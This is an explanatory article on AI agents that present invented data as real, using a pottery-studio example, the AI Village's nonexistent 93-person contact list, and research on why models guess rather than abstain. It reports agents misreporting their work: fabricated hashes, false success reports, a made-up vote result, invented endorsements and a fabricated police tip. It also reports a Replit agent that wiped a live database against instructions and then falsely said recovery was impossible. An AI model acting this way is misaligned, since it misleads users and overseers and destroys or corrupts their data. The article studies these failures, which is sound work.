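# Confabulated data in AI agents: judging an agent's claim that it can rebuild missing information

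## What confabulated data is, and how it differs from a misreading

An AI agent is a language model that works toward a goal over many steps by calling tools, such as a file search or an email program. Agents sometimes give their users confabulated data, which looks like ordinary records but doesn't come from any file, message or database. Examples include made-up customer lists and measurements. In the AI Village, a public experiment with groups of agents, the confabulated data was a contact list of 93 people.

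Suppose the owner of a pottery studio asks her agent for last month's workshop sign-up list. Nobody saved one. People gave their names at the door, and the only record is a note the agent wrote for itself: "Workshop went well, 12 sign-ups." The agent searches the studio's shared folder, finds nothing, and replies with a twelve-row table of names, email addresses and dates.

A language model takes in text and produces text, so it uses a tool by writing a tool call, a short structured request that names the tool and supplies the details (here, a search of the folder for "sign-up"). The software that runs the agent carries out the request and places the tool result, the text or data the tool returns, in the context window. This window is the text the model can draw on when it writes its next step. The model's answer can depend only on what is in the window and what the model retains from training.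 Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations*, describe the cycle as a loop of reasoning, execution, perception and memorisation, which runs as often as the goal requires.

The same software keeps a trace, which is the record of the agent's tool calls and their results. The context window has limited room, and a new session usually starts with a fresh one, so many agents also keep memory notes, which they write for themselves and see again in later sessions. The line about twelve sign-ups is a memory note.

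An agent's answer sometimes isn't based on a tool result simply because the agent answered before the result arrived. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) describes a test setup in which models often wrote a tool call and a final answer in the same output. The software prioritized the final answer and closed the task, so the tool never ran. Of 469 wrong-answer traces from proprietary models in which no tool had run, 462 followed this pattern.

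### A definition by source

Confabulated data means records or values that an agent presents as real although no source it had contains or implies them. A value is grounded if it appears in a tool result or other source the agent received, or if someone could compute it from one. In the studio's table, the number of rows, twelve, is grounded because it comes from the memory note, but the names, addresses and dates are not grounded. The correct row count makes the rest of the table more persuasive than it should be.

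*Beyond Final Answers* (Badave, Borse and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal version of this idea. It represents a trace as a series of steps, each with a thought, an action and an observation ω. The evidence available at step *t* is the set of all observations the agent has received so far, *E*ₜ = {ω₁, …, ωₜ₋₁}. Content is consistent with the evidence when every entity, value and claim in it either appears in *E*ₜ or follows from it. The paper's full definition of a hallucination also covers breaches of the task's rules and of the agent's role, but the evidence condition is the relevant part for a list of records. Once *E*ₜ is extended to include whatever the user supplied, a row is confabulated if it neither appears there nor follows from it.

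Memory notes need some caution as evidence because the agent wrote them. A note is only as reliable as the tool result it was copied from. If the studio's agent saved its twelve invented rows as a note, a search next month would find them, and they would then appear to have a real source.

Under this definition, confabulated data can happen to be true. One of the twelve names might belong to a person who really came, but that row would still have no record behind it, and the owner couldn't use it to judge whether the other eleven are correct. The philosopher Bernecker (2017) takes the same position on human memory in *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation*, arguing that confabulations are distinguished by their lack of the right causal history and so can be true by chance.

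### Misreadings, miscalculations, lies and synthetic data

Suppose the folder does hold a sign-up file, with one column for the sign-up date and another for the workshop date. If the agent reports the date from the wrong column, it has misread the file. The owner can open the file to check the date, which she can't do with confabulated data because there is no source file.

In a miscalculation, the agent reads the inputs correctly but calculates the wrong result. For example, if three people each paid a $20 deposit, the agent might report $80 in deposits. Redoing the sum fixes the error.

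A lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false. An agent would come close to lying if its written reasoning contained the line "folder empty, will make up names" and its reply then credited the names to the folder. Without a line like that, the trace can show only that the reply and the tool results disagree. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "dishonest", but it applies the label by comparing the reply with the tool result, without having to establish intent. The label covers, for example, an agent that replies "I am not able to access account balances" when its tool exists to fetch balances and has just failed for an unrelated reason.

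Synthetic data can look identical to the studio's table. Suppose the owner wants to test a new mailing form, asks for twelve made-up sign-ups, and gets twelve rows under the heading "test data". That is fine, but only the heading distinguishes these rows from the studio's table. If someone pastes them into another file without it, the studio will have records of twelve customers who don't exist.

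### Where the lines blur

The hardest case is an incomplete file. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) made tools fail on purpose and compared the agents' answers with the correct ones. In one run, a file read returned only half of the rows. The agent added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000 "across all rows", when the true figure was $48,750. Every number in the sum was real, but the agent had no basis for claiming that it had covered all the rows.

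Kaynar and colleagues grade that answer as fabricated, which is reasonable from the point of view of someone who has to use the number. By the definition above, it is closer to a misreading, since the agent treated part of the file as the whole file. The distinction matters in practice because a check that compares the answer with the tool results will tend to pass it, as the rows the agent received do add up to $32,000. If the agent had written the missing half of the file itself, the rows it wrote would have been confabulated data.

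In an unsignalled failure, a tool's result looks like success but lacks usable data. Sethi and colleagues give the example of a bank tool that returns a success status with the string "#Zx!!" where the balance should be. An agent that replies with a balance of $4,182.30 has invented it. An agent that passes on "#Zx!!" as the balance has repeated something in the tool result, which the researchers call relay and also count as fabrication. They put reading missing data as zero in the same group, and this mistake is easy to overlook. An empty search result implies that the search found nothing, but it doesn't support the further claim that "nobody signed up".

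Sometimes the source exists but the agent never obtains it. In *Agent-Diff*, Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026) tested agents on replicas of workplace software. An agent running the model Kimi K2 found the right file, but each download came back empty because its command did not follow a redirect. A working command would have retrieved the real data. After fifteen steps of failed workarounds, the agent renamed a folder using placeholder data, meaning made-up values to be replaced later. Presenting such a value as real is still confabulation, which is why the definition refers to the sources the agent had, not the sources that exist.

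Guesses are harder to classify. Say the agent sees that two attendees work at a firm whose email addresses all follow the pattern firstname.lastname, and it fills in a third colleague's address the same way. The pattern makes that address likely but doesn't guarantee it. Pysklo and colleagues distinguish guessing without checking from asserting invented facts as known truth. By that distinction, the address is a guess as long as the table marks it as one.

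Published taxonomies of agent errors describe most of these errors under other names. *AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) sorts errors into five categories and fourteen sub-categories, mostly by the stage of work in which they arise, so an invented fact appears under "planning".

| What the agent did | Names in published taxonomies |
|---|---|
| Referred to a file or earlier result that does not exist | Referential hallucination (Badave and colleagues); context hallucination (Pysklo and colleagues); memory retrieval hallucination (Lin and colleagues) |
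| Stated an invented name, identifier or value as fact | Fabrication (Sethi and colleagues); answer fabrication (Kaynar and colleagues); parameter hallucination (Pysklo and colleagues) |
| Reported a step it never carried out | Procedural hallucination (Badave and colleagues); action hallucination (Pysklo and colleagues); execution hallucination (Lin and colleagues) |
| Misrepresented a real source | Summarize misalign (Liu and colleagues) |
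| Computed wrongly from real data | Math reasoning (Liu and colleagues) |

Despite its name, the "error confabulation" that Kaynar and colleagues list is a kind of misreading, in which an agent misreads an error message and builds on the wrong premise. The types also occur together. In the industrial traces that Badave and colleagues studied, nearly half of those with a hallucination contained more than one type.

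### The word "confabulation"

The term comes from the study of memory disorders. Korsakoff first described confabulation in patients with amnesia, according to the review *Substance abuse and susceptibility to false memory formation*. In 1901 Bonhoeffer separated a spontaneous, dream-like form from a "confabulation of embarrassment" that covers a gap in memory. Researchers now usually distinguish between spontaneous and provoked confabulation. A provoked confabulation is a response to a direct question, as *Confabulations in Cases of Dementia* explains. The studio's table would count as provoked because the owner asked for it.

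*Stranger than Fiction* describes Henry, a patient whose memory suffered after frontal brain damage. He correctly reports that he is married with four children. When asked how long he has been married, he says four months, though it has been thirty years. When asked how he can have four children after four months, he says they are adopted, which is also false. Henry doesn't intend to deceive anyone. He is filling the gaps in his memory with whatever seems plausible given what he still knows.

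Confabulated accounts can go unnoticed. *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness* describes MG, a patient waiting for a CT scan who told the radiologist that he was only there with a friend. He said the friend's neurologist had noticed that MG had problems too and had sent him for a scan. The friend did not exist, but the radiologist suspected nothing, because someone who doesn't know the patient's circumstances can judge the story by little except its plausibility.

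The usual word for this in language models is "hallucination", but it is used very loosely. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, audited research papers with the word in their titles and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, object that a hallucination is a false perception, whereas a language model perceives nothing and makes things up. They prefer "confabulation", though they concede that it is less familiar and less vivid. Others object that "confabulation" also comes from psychiatry and also invites people to picture a mind, as *Confabulation* (2024) records. In a survey of researchers cited by Kim and colleagues, about 40% favoured "fabrication", which is plain English but can suggest intent.

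Technical authors have since given "confabulation" narrower meanings that conflict. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* uses it only for answers that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. Its example is a model that names the right target of a cancer drug on some runs and a wrong one on others. Kim and colleagues use the word only for confident errors that persist through every rephrasing and change of settings, which would exclude that example because the model is sometimes right. Both definitions suit questions with a known answer, but a sign-up list that never existed has no correct rows for a rerun to recover. Defining confabulation by where the data came from avoids this problem.

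The analogy with patients is limited. *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* (de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues, 2026) places the likeness in observable behaviour, namely gap-filling and a pull toward coherence. The mechanisms differ fundamentally. Human confabulation involves a failure to monitor memories within a conscious system, while a model predicts the next piece of text from statistical patterns. So Henry's sincerity is no evidence that a model is sincere, or that it believes anything. The behavioural likeness extends to healthy people, who, like models, can easily make an invented answer sound right. For *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026), researchers had people answer questions they did not know the answers to. One reply about a US retirement account invented a flat 15% withdrawal tax, but used only terms that belong to the language of financial regulation.

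### Four statements inside one claim

Suppose the owner asks where the table came from, and the agent replies that it rebuilt last month's list from the studio's records and verified it. This is a reconstruction claim, an agent's statement that it has enough information to rebuild a missing dataset, or that it has done so. It contains four statements:

1. The list existed.
2. The surviving evidence is enough to rebuild it.
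3. The agent has rebuilt it.
4. Somebody or something has checked the result.

An agent's claim that a list existed can be false even when the rows it supplies are accurate. If twelve people had signed up by email, an agent could compile an accurate list from the inbox even if nobody had ever kept one. That list would be new, so the owner should not describe it as a recovered record. The owner can check for an original by looking for signs of it, such as a save in the trace.

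Even if the data once existed, the remaining evidence may not be enough to rebuild it. Suppose the studio had a list and lost it, and only the memory note is left. The note's count of twelve fits any twelve names, so the agent can't use it to work out who was on the list. If the agent's table matched the lost list, that would be luck, or the agent would have used a source it hasn't named. The test is to ask what the remaining material could determine, before anyone looks at the table's rows.

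An agent can have all the evidence it needs and still not use it. All twelve emails may be in the inbox, but the agent might open only seven and make up the other five rows. Only comparing each row with its source would reveal this.

A reader also needs to test the word "verified" separately, by finding the checking step in the trace and seeing what it compared. Pysklo and colleagues publish a trace with no such step. They had asked an agent running Claude Haiku 4.5 to create a hub, a shared collection of files in the storage service Box, and to add the files of model results from a certain folder. The agent listed the folder and found eight such files. It then tried an unsuitable function, received an empty response, and saw that the only existing collection was called "Favorites". Its closing summary stated that it had created the hub, added the eight files and verified the result. This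 is a false success, a report that a task was done when the state of the system shows it was not.

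## The 93-person contact list and other invented records

In June 2025, four agents in the AI Village spent four days trying to recover a contact list that had never existed. The main account is *Season 2 Recap* by AI Digest, which runs the Village. AI Digest also has a day-by-day timeline of the project, *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*. A language model wrote most of the timeline, which carries a warning about inaccuracies, so the recap is the better source where the two differ. But the timeline reproduces some of the original messages and includes details missing from the recap.

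Each agent in the Village had its own computer with internet access, and they shared a group chat that human visitors could join. The agents ran for two hours a day with little supervision and kept their own memory notes. In mid-May they took on the goal of writing a story and celebrating it with 100 people in person. By June the agents were OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.

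The team had already lost time to invented facts. o3, whose main job was to find a venue, began its search with a budget that didn't exist and later claimed to have a phone for calling venues. According to the timeline, another model, o4-mini, said on its first day that the story draft was about 4,500 words long, although it had never opened the draft. Adam, one of the organisers, told it that "it's ok if you don't know all the answers", but that making things up would confuse the other agents.

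### An invented list and an empty file

After weeks without a venue, the organisers told the agents to pick a public park. Sonnet made a sign-up form and started advertising the event on Twitter. o3 then brought up a mailing list of 93 people, for no reason the organisers could see.

The false statement was that a list existed. Opening the sign-up form's response page, which shows how many responses have arrived, would have been enough to cast doubt on it. A later message from Adam shows that the agents had come to believe the form had collected responses and then lost them. The number 93 was also unlikely. According to the timeline, none of the forms worked for the public on 11 June, and the links that o3 shared led to error pages. When Opus opened the response page on 16 June, it found eight real sign-ups.

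o3 then told Sonnet to look up the list. Sonnet took this as an instruction to create a file, and made an empty one called "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93" (*Resonance* was the title of the story). An export is a copy saved from data that a program already holds, so the name implied that 93 contacts were stored somewhere. An empty file with that name is also what one would expect to find if a real export had gone wrong, which made it more misleading than no file at all.

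Again the false statement was that the list existed. Sonnet had made the file because of o3's message, so the file added no support for the statement. Checking the file's creation time and author would have shown this in seconds. The other agents typically complied with o3 too. AI Digest's *o3*, a profile of the model's time in the Village, counts 192 requests from o3 to other agents. They agreed to 96% and followed through on 71%.

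### Four days of searching

All four agents joined the search. Several people in the chat repeatedly told them that the file had never existed, but the agents kept looking. By then the list was in their memory notes. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* explains that repeated summarising can reduce such notes to a bare conclusion, which an agent then takes as fact in its next session.

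On 13 June Adam wrote to the agents that their belief about lost responses was "categorically" incorrect. He thought that one of them had hallucinated the responses and that all of them had then recorded this in memory. His word deserved more weight than their notes because the organisers keep a log of everything the agents do. An agent without access to that log could still have asked who saved the list, when, and from what source, and no agent could have answered.

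The two accounts differ on when this began. In the timeline, the agents refer to the list on 3 June, a week before they settle on a park, while in the recap they invent it after choosing the park. Adam's message fits the recap's order better, because a four-day search that began around 10 June would still have been under way when he wrote. At two hours a day, the search took about eight hours of each agent's running time, shortly before an event planned for 18 June.

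According to the timeline, o3 reported SHA-256 hashes for files that didn't exist. SHA-256 turns the contents of a file into a string of 64 characters, which people use to confirm that two copies of a file are identical. Computing a hash requires having the file, so by reporting hashes, o3 falsely implied that it had handled and checked the data. The easy way to check was to look in the trace for the command that produced the hash, or to ask another agent to open the file. The recap doesn't mention the hashes, so this detail comes only from the model-written summary.

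### Three rebuilt lists

Eventually Opus tried to "rebuild" the list from its own mailbox and ended up with the other agents and the Village's helpdesk. Sonnet did much the same and added three venue contacts. o3's version eventually included some San Francisco media outlets as well.

By now the agents were also acting on the false claims that the surviving evidence was enough to rebuild the list and that they had rebuilt it. A mailbox can supply only the people who appear in its messages, and these agents had mostly written to one another and to venues. They could have found the error by reading the addresses, or by counting them, since there were only a handful rather than 93.

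Every address on Opus's list was in its mailbox, but the claim that the list had been recovered was false. The same would be true of a sign-up list compiled from the studio's inbox. A checker who only traced each address to an email would have missed the false claim.

After four days the agents gave up and acknowledged that the list had never existed. The event went ahead in Dolores Park, and 23 people came.

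Another of o3's inventions during the same project was corrected much sooner. Visitors had urged the agents to hold a public vote on whether o3 should stay in charge. When they asked for the result, o3 made one up in its own favour. AI Village's *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, an essay by the organisers, reports that Sonnet then checked the actual numbers and found that 9 of the 13 votes were against o3. Checking the tally once was enough to correct that claim, but the contact list had no tally to check, and the agents treated each failed search as a reason to look somewhere else.

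### Emails to addresses that nobody had

The same essay describes a later episode in which four Claude models in the Village tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists over two weeks. The models had made up most of the addresses, so only a few dozen messages reached a person. The email system detected the invented addresses only after the models had sent the messages.

Most of the emails also contained false statements. The agents were promoting a tool that checks whether people are eligible for benefits, and two representatives of the charity Heifer International had each turned it down. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reasoned that the polite refusal "shows they read and reviewed our tool", and told the other agents that the charity had validated it. Dozens of emails later, Claude Opus 4.1 was saying that Heifer had validated the tool and was deploying it globally. Opus had received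 one of the refusals itself, and its memory notes recorded both that refusal and Sonnet 4.5's claim.

Sonnet 3.7 made up testimonials from nonexistent teachers and player numbers for a puzzle game the agents had built. In its reasoning at that point, it wrote only "User growth/traction metrics to demonstrate relevance", which describes the kind of number the email needed but not where the number would come from. The organisers had run 16 models by then and had found many falsehoods that happened to suit the agent's task, but no case in which an agent wrote down an intention to lie and then lied.

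### Replit: invented people and a recovery that worked

Agents in the Village claimed they could recover data that had never existed. An agent on the coding platform Replit made the opposite error in July 2025, when it told its user that real data could not be recovered.

The user was Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses. He was building an app by describing what he wanted in plain language and letting Replit's agent write the code. Gil reports in *Replit's AI Agent Wipes Company's Codebase During Vibecoding Session* that by the fourth day the agent had produced fake reports, invented people, and begun overwriting the company's real database with fake entries. Lemkin complained at the time that the agent kept covering up bugs with fake data. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) adds that the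 agent created a database of 4,000 fictional people. The Register lists this as a separate error, so those records were not a replacement for the ones the agent deleted.

On the eighth day by Gil's count, or after nine days by SaaStr's, the agent ran a command that wiped the live database, although Lemkin had told it to make no further changes. According to SaaStr, the database held 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles. The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback (a return to an earlier saved state) was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and on 19 July he posted that it had worked.

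This time the data had existed, and enough survived to restore it. The agent was wrong only in claiming that it could not be restored. The Stack pointed out that, according to Replit's quick-start guide, a rollback also reverts "any database changes". SaaStr reports that the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups. Its claim about rollback therefore had no more basis than a made-up address. Lemkin told Fortune (2025) that, given what he had since learned, he would have challenged the agent's account of the deletion.

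People tend to find an admission of failure more believable than a boast, and the agent's admission came with an apology for a "catastrophic failure on my part". The agent also said that it had "panicked" when database queries came back empty, but it gave this explanation afterwards, in reply to questions, and nothing shows that it describes what caused the deletion. An agent's statement that data is unrecoverable needs the same evidence as a statement that it can rebuild the data, because wrongly accepting it can stop people from recovering the data. SaaStr says the agent's false statement nearly prevented the recovery in this case.

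The rollback didn't solve the earlier problem of the invented people. A rollback restores whatever was in the database at the chosen moment, including any fake entries the agent had already written. Someone in Lemkin's position would still have to separate real executives from fictional ones afterward.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. The company announced that it would separate development and live databases by default and add a mode in which users can plan with the agent without letting it change anything. SaaStr says Replit also gave the agent access to the documentation it had lacked.

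### A study without its experiment

An agent can have real data and still misdescribe what the data measures. In September 2025 the Village's agents set out to design, run and write up an experiment with human participants on how an AI's personality affects people's trust in it. AI Digest reports, again in a model-written summary, that after two weeks the agents had 39 of the 126 responses they needed, and that they then discovered they had never implemented the experimental conditions.

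An experiment's conditions are the different treatments its groups receive. In this study, they would have been AI personalities for participants to react to. The 39 people's answers were real data, but without conditions they had not taken part in any comparison. If the agents had then written a table of trust scores by personality, they would have had no source for the column assigning each person to a personality.

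It would have been false to say that the experimental dataset existed. Counting the responses would not have exposed this, because the survey did have responses. An easy way to check was to take the survey several times as a participant and see whether anything changed between attempts. The agents found the problem themselves.

An invented test result is easier to expose. When the Village's agents were measuring their own abilities, Sonnet 3.7 reported that it had successfully programmed a controller for wheeled robots. According to the organisers' essay, the model had run no tests and had no robot to run them on. A search of the trace would have found no test run.

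### Two cases from July 2026

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), an Associated Press report, explains that Anthropic was running an automated test in which the model made up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carried them out. One page, on a police site about unsolved murders, had a form for tips. The instructions prohibited actions such as logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit submitting forms.

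Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the tip from Anthropic's report. The model wrote "I recall seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, but Anthropic noted that the page contained no description of a perpetrator. The model took only the street from the page and invented the sighting and the description. The real street made the invented details easier to believe, as the number twelve did in the pottery studio's table.

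Comparing the tip with the page would have shown in under a minute that the description was missing. But the police could not have known from the tip that a language model had written it during a test, because Anthropic held the trace. Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never gone to investigators. They called the delay in detecting and reporting the incident unacceptable. Anthropic has since switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

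The other case happened in the Village two weeks earlier, when the agents were playing assistants to a fictional client who owned a letterpress print studio and was planning an anniversary festival. On 2 July, according to AI Digest, Gemini 3.5 Flash invented a contact email, a street address and two planning dates. It also said that a particular shop had the right paper in stock at $131.25 a pack, a price precise enough to make the claim look like the result of a search. It later admitted that this was "a simulated estimate generated without a live web search".

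Other participants caught each of these inventions the same day, whereas the contact list went uncaught for four days. Newer models may be better at catching inventions, but these were also easier to catch. The client had given a brief that the others could compare Gemini's work with, and anyone can look up an address or a paper price. Gemini still made up staff members the next day for a different fictional client, a bookstore owner. A model wrote the summary of that week too, though it quotes Gemini's admission directly.

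Neither agent claimed to be restoring lost data. The tip was a single made-up record, and Gemini filled in details that a plan seemed to need.

### What the cases cannot show about frequency

None of these episodes gives a rate, because a rate requires a count of the occasions on which an agent could have invented something and didn't. The rate also depends heavily on what one counts. AI Digest's *AI Village dataset* lists about 37,000 sessions in which agents used their computers. If the contact list counts as one invention in 37,000 sessions, the rate is about 0.003%. If one instead counts outreach emails from Claude models, most of about 300 contained something false. The studio owner can't use either figure to estimate how likely her agent is to make up a sign-up list. It also isn't clear whether the contact list should count as one invention, by o3, or as four, since every agent on the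 team came to rely on it.

The known cases are also a skewed sample, because something had to expose each of them. Invented email addresses bounce, and a rollback either works or fails, but a tally of known cases will miss a plausible invented figure in a report that nobody checks. People also write up the strange and funny episodes and pass over the many sessions in which an agent correctly reported that a file was missing. That selection makes confabulation look more common than it is, while the undetected cases make it look rarer, and the anecdotes don't show which effect is larger.

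Comparisons between models have the same weakness. The organisers regard o3 as unusually prone to invention, and they may well be right, but o3 sent no outreach emails. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 sent seven each. Gemini's were truthful, while some of GPT-5's contained made-up endorsements. The Claude models sent dozens each and often began to drift from the facts only after five to ten emails, so a model that stopped at seven had less opportunity to go wrong. Models also change quickly, so o3's record in the Village, which it left in November 2025, is weak evidence about the agents people use a year later.

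The organisers warn researchers who use their archive to treat an agent's narration "as a claim, not ground truth" and to check it against the screenshots. Anyone using the archive to estimate how often agents invent data would have to check a random sample of sessions this way, including the uneventful ones.

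## Why language models fill gaps with plausible data

The invented records described so far all looked plausible. The email addresses were formatted like real ones, the paper had a price per pack, and the police tip read like a real tip. Language models produce such material for several reasons, some much better supported by evidence than others.

### A predictable form with unpredictable contents

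A language model writes by repeatedly estimating which token (a word or piece of a word) is likely to come next, then choosing one. Suppose the pottery studio's agent has just written a table heading with the columns "Name", "Email" and "Date". The next row will very likely contain a person's name, an email address that resembles it, and a date last month. The model can predict this pattern without any information about the workshop, but it can't predict which name, so it spreads its estimate over thousands of them. It still writes only one name in each row, and the table doesn't show whether that name had a one-in-a-thousand or a nine-in-ten chance of being right.

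In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. Three chatbots also gave three different titles for his doctoral thesis, which all sounded like computer science theses but were wrong.

The paper goes on to prove that some errors of this kind follow from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text. This holds even if every statement in the text is true. The proof compares writing a true statement with the easier job of recognising one. Take a test set in which half the statements are true and half are random errors. Use the model as a classifier by counting a statement as true if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number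 of possible errors. Then:

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in classifying) − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

Here |*V*| is the number of valid responses. The last term, δ, measures a mismatch between the model's probabilities and those in the training data, and pretraining tends to make it small. A question about a birthday has two valid responses (the right date and "I don't know") and 364 wrong ones, so |*V*|/|*E*| is about 0.005. If the model misclassifies 30% of the statements and δ is 0.02, at least 57% of its answers will be wrong.

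Classifying is hardest for facts that follow no pattern. A person's name gives no clue to their birthday, so the birthday itself needs to be in the training text, preferably more than once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the theory predicts that the model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. A sign-up list that nobody saved isn't in the training text.

This is the best-supported cause on the list because it rests on a proof, but the proof covers only models that have just been pretrained. Later training can teach a model to decline to answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, the company's summary of the paper, says that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. The remaining causes concern why agents so often fail to abstain.

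### The cost of leaving a blank

After pretraining, developers train a model further to follow instructions and avoid falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues argue that models still make things up after this stage because most tests reward guessing. They compare the model to a student taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, so the student should never leave a blank. Of ten widely used benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) they examined, nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". Developers use benchmark scores to decide which models and training methods to keep, so, on this argument, they end up with models that guess.

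A penalty for errors changes the best strategy. Say a right answer scores 1, a blank scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −*c*, and let *p* be the probability that the model's answer is right. The expected score for answering is:

*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × (−*c*) = *p*(1 + *c*) − *c*

Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer loses *c* points, and a blank scores 0. If the model has probability *p* of being right, answering raises its expected score only when *p* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*). With *c* = 0 the threshold is 0, so any guess with a chance of being right has a higher expected score than a blank. With *c* = 3 the threshold is 3/4, so the model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

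| Penalty *c* | Answer only if *p* exceeds | Expected score if *p* = 0.3 | Expected score if *p* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 75% | −1.8 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 90% | −6.0 | −1.0 |

(The 2025 paper pairs the 75% threshold with a penalty of 2. That is a slip, as its own formula gives 3.)

A later version of the argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tests how scoring affects a simple remedy. The model answers each of 4,326 factual questions twice and abstains if it judges that its answers disagree. This reduced errors in all four frontier models tested, but also lowered their accuracy. GPT-5's fell from 0.49 to 0.42, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the remedy. When the question stated a penalty of 1 for errors, the same remedy raised GPT-5's score from 0.18 to 0.30. At penalties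 of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the remedy, which is worse than if they had never answered.

The experiment supports the claim that accuracy scores discourage abstention. Whether those scores caused the models' habit of guessing is harder to establish, because that would require training otherwise identical models under different scoring rules. Benchmarks are also only one source of pressure. Another is human raters, who often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025). Developers use such ratings to train a reward model, which then scores the language model's answers during training, so the raters' preference carries over to the language model.

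The argument also explains the studio's table less well than it explains a guessed birthday. A guessed birthday has some chance of being right, but the chance of guessing a stranger's name and email address is practically zero. A strict grader with *c* = 0 would therefore give the invented table and a blank the same score. Guessing would raise the score only if the grader couldn't check the rows and gave credit for a complete-looking table. That can happen, since some benchmarks use language models as graders, and Kalai and colleagues note that these occasionally mark a bluff as correct. Otherwise, the invented table would have to come from a habit of answering that the model learned on questions where guessing did raise its score.

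Some errors don't come from guessing. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that models also repeat common human misconceptions, which may have appeared many times in their training data. A penalty for guessing would do little about a false claim to which the model assigns a high probability. But this objection hardly applies to invented contact lists, because the names in them don't come from popular misconceptions.

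The proposed fix has had mixed results. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) told twelve versions of small open models the scoring rule. Raising the stated threshold from 50% to 90%, which should make a model abstain more, made these models abstain slightly less when they had no further instruction. The threshold still made almost no difference when Moon gave them the probability that a proposed answer was correct, so that they only had to compare two numbers. Larger models respond more. All four frontier models in the earlier experiment abstained more as the threshold rose, though still too little. GPT-4o can also abstain too much. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), it abstained half the time when its confidence was 80% and the stated threshold was only about 46%.

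These results are stronger evidence against the remedy than against the diagnosis, because a model trained to guess may well keep guessing when a prompt gives it new rules. Training might do more than changing the prompt. One study that Moon reviews found that models trained for a single high penalty did better than models with a cut-off applied from outside. In another, training with abstention as an option led models to abstain every time, which would make an agent useless.

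### Signals that arrive too late

Research on the internal workings of language models suggests that they usually contain an internal signal that an answer is missing, but that this signal often doesn't stop them from inventing one.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied ten open models on questions with and without answers. Before a model writes its first word, it scores every possible first token. The researchers took the highest score among tokens that begin an answer ("According to") and subtracted the highest score among tokens that begin an abstention ("Unsure"). A positive difference means the model leans toward answering. The sign of the difference matched what the models did in 97.6% of cases.

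The difference was usually lower for unanswerable questions. It was higher for a random answerable question than for a random unanswerable one about 81% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. So the models did carry information about whether they could answer. But they still leaned toward answering 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for the best model to 41% for the worst.

To find out why, the researchers identified the parts of each network that influence whether the model answers or abstains. A language model processes text through a sequence of layers. Parts in the earlier layers pushed toward answering, and parts in later layers pushed toward abstaining, often too weakly to reverse the result. When the researchers amplified the parts that promote answering, wrongful abstentions almost disappeared. Amplifying the parts that promote abstention, even a thousandfold,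 left wrongful answers largely unchanged. A small separate program that read the activity of these parts was 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the model at choosing between answering and abstaining. Because the network contained information that the model did not fully use, the researchers call this kind of hallucination a failure of control rather than a lack of knowledge.

One of their three question sets resembles the studio's problem, because its unanswerable questions need facts from several documents and the researchers had removed one of those documents. But the study put single questions to models far smaller than those behind most commercial agents, and it didn't involve tools. Its results make it plausible that the same mechanism operates in an agent with an empty folder, but they don't show that it does.

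Nguyen and colleagues cite studies from this line of research that found circuits for recognising entities, such as people and places, and traced some hallucinations to misfires in those circuits. Recognising an entity is a poor guide to whether the model has the particular fact someone wants. For example, a well-known charity's name may appear throughout the training text even if its partnerships officer's email address never does.

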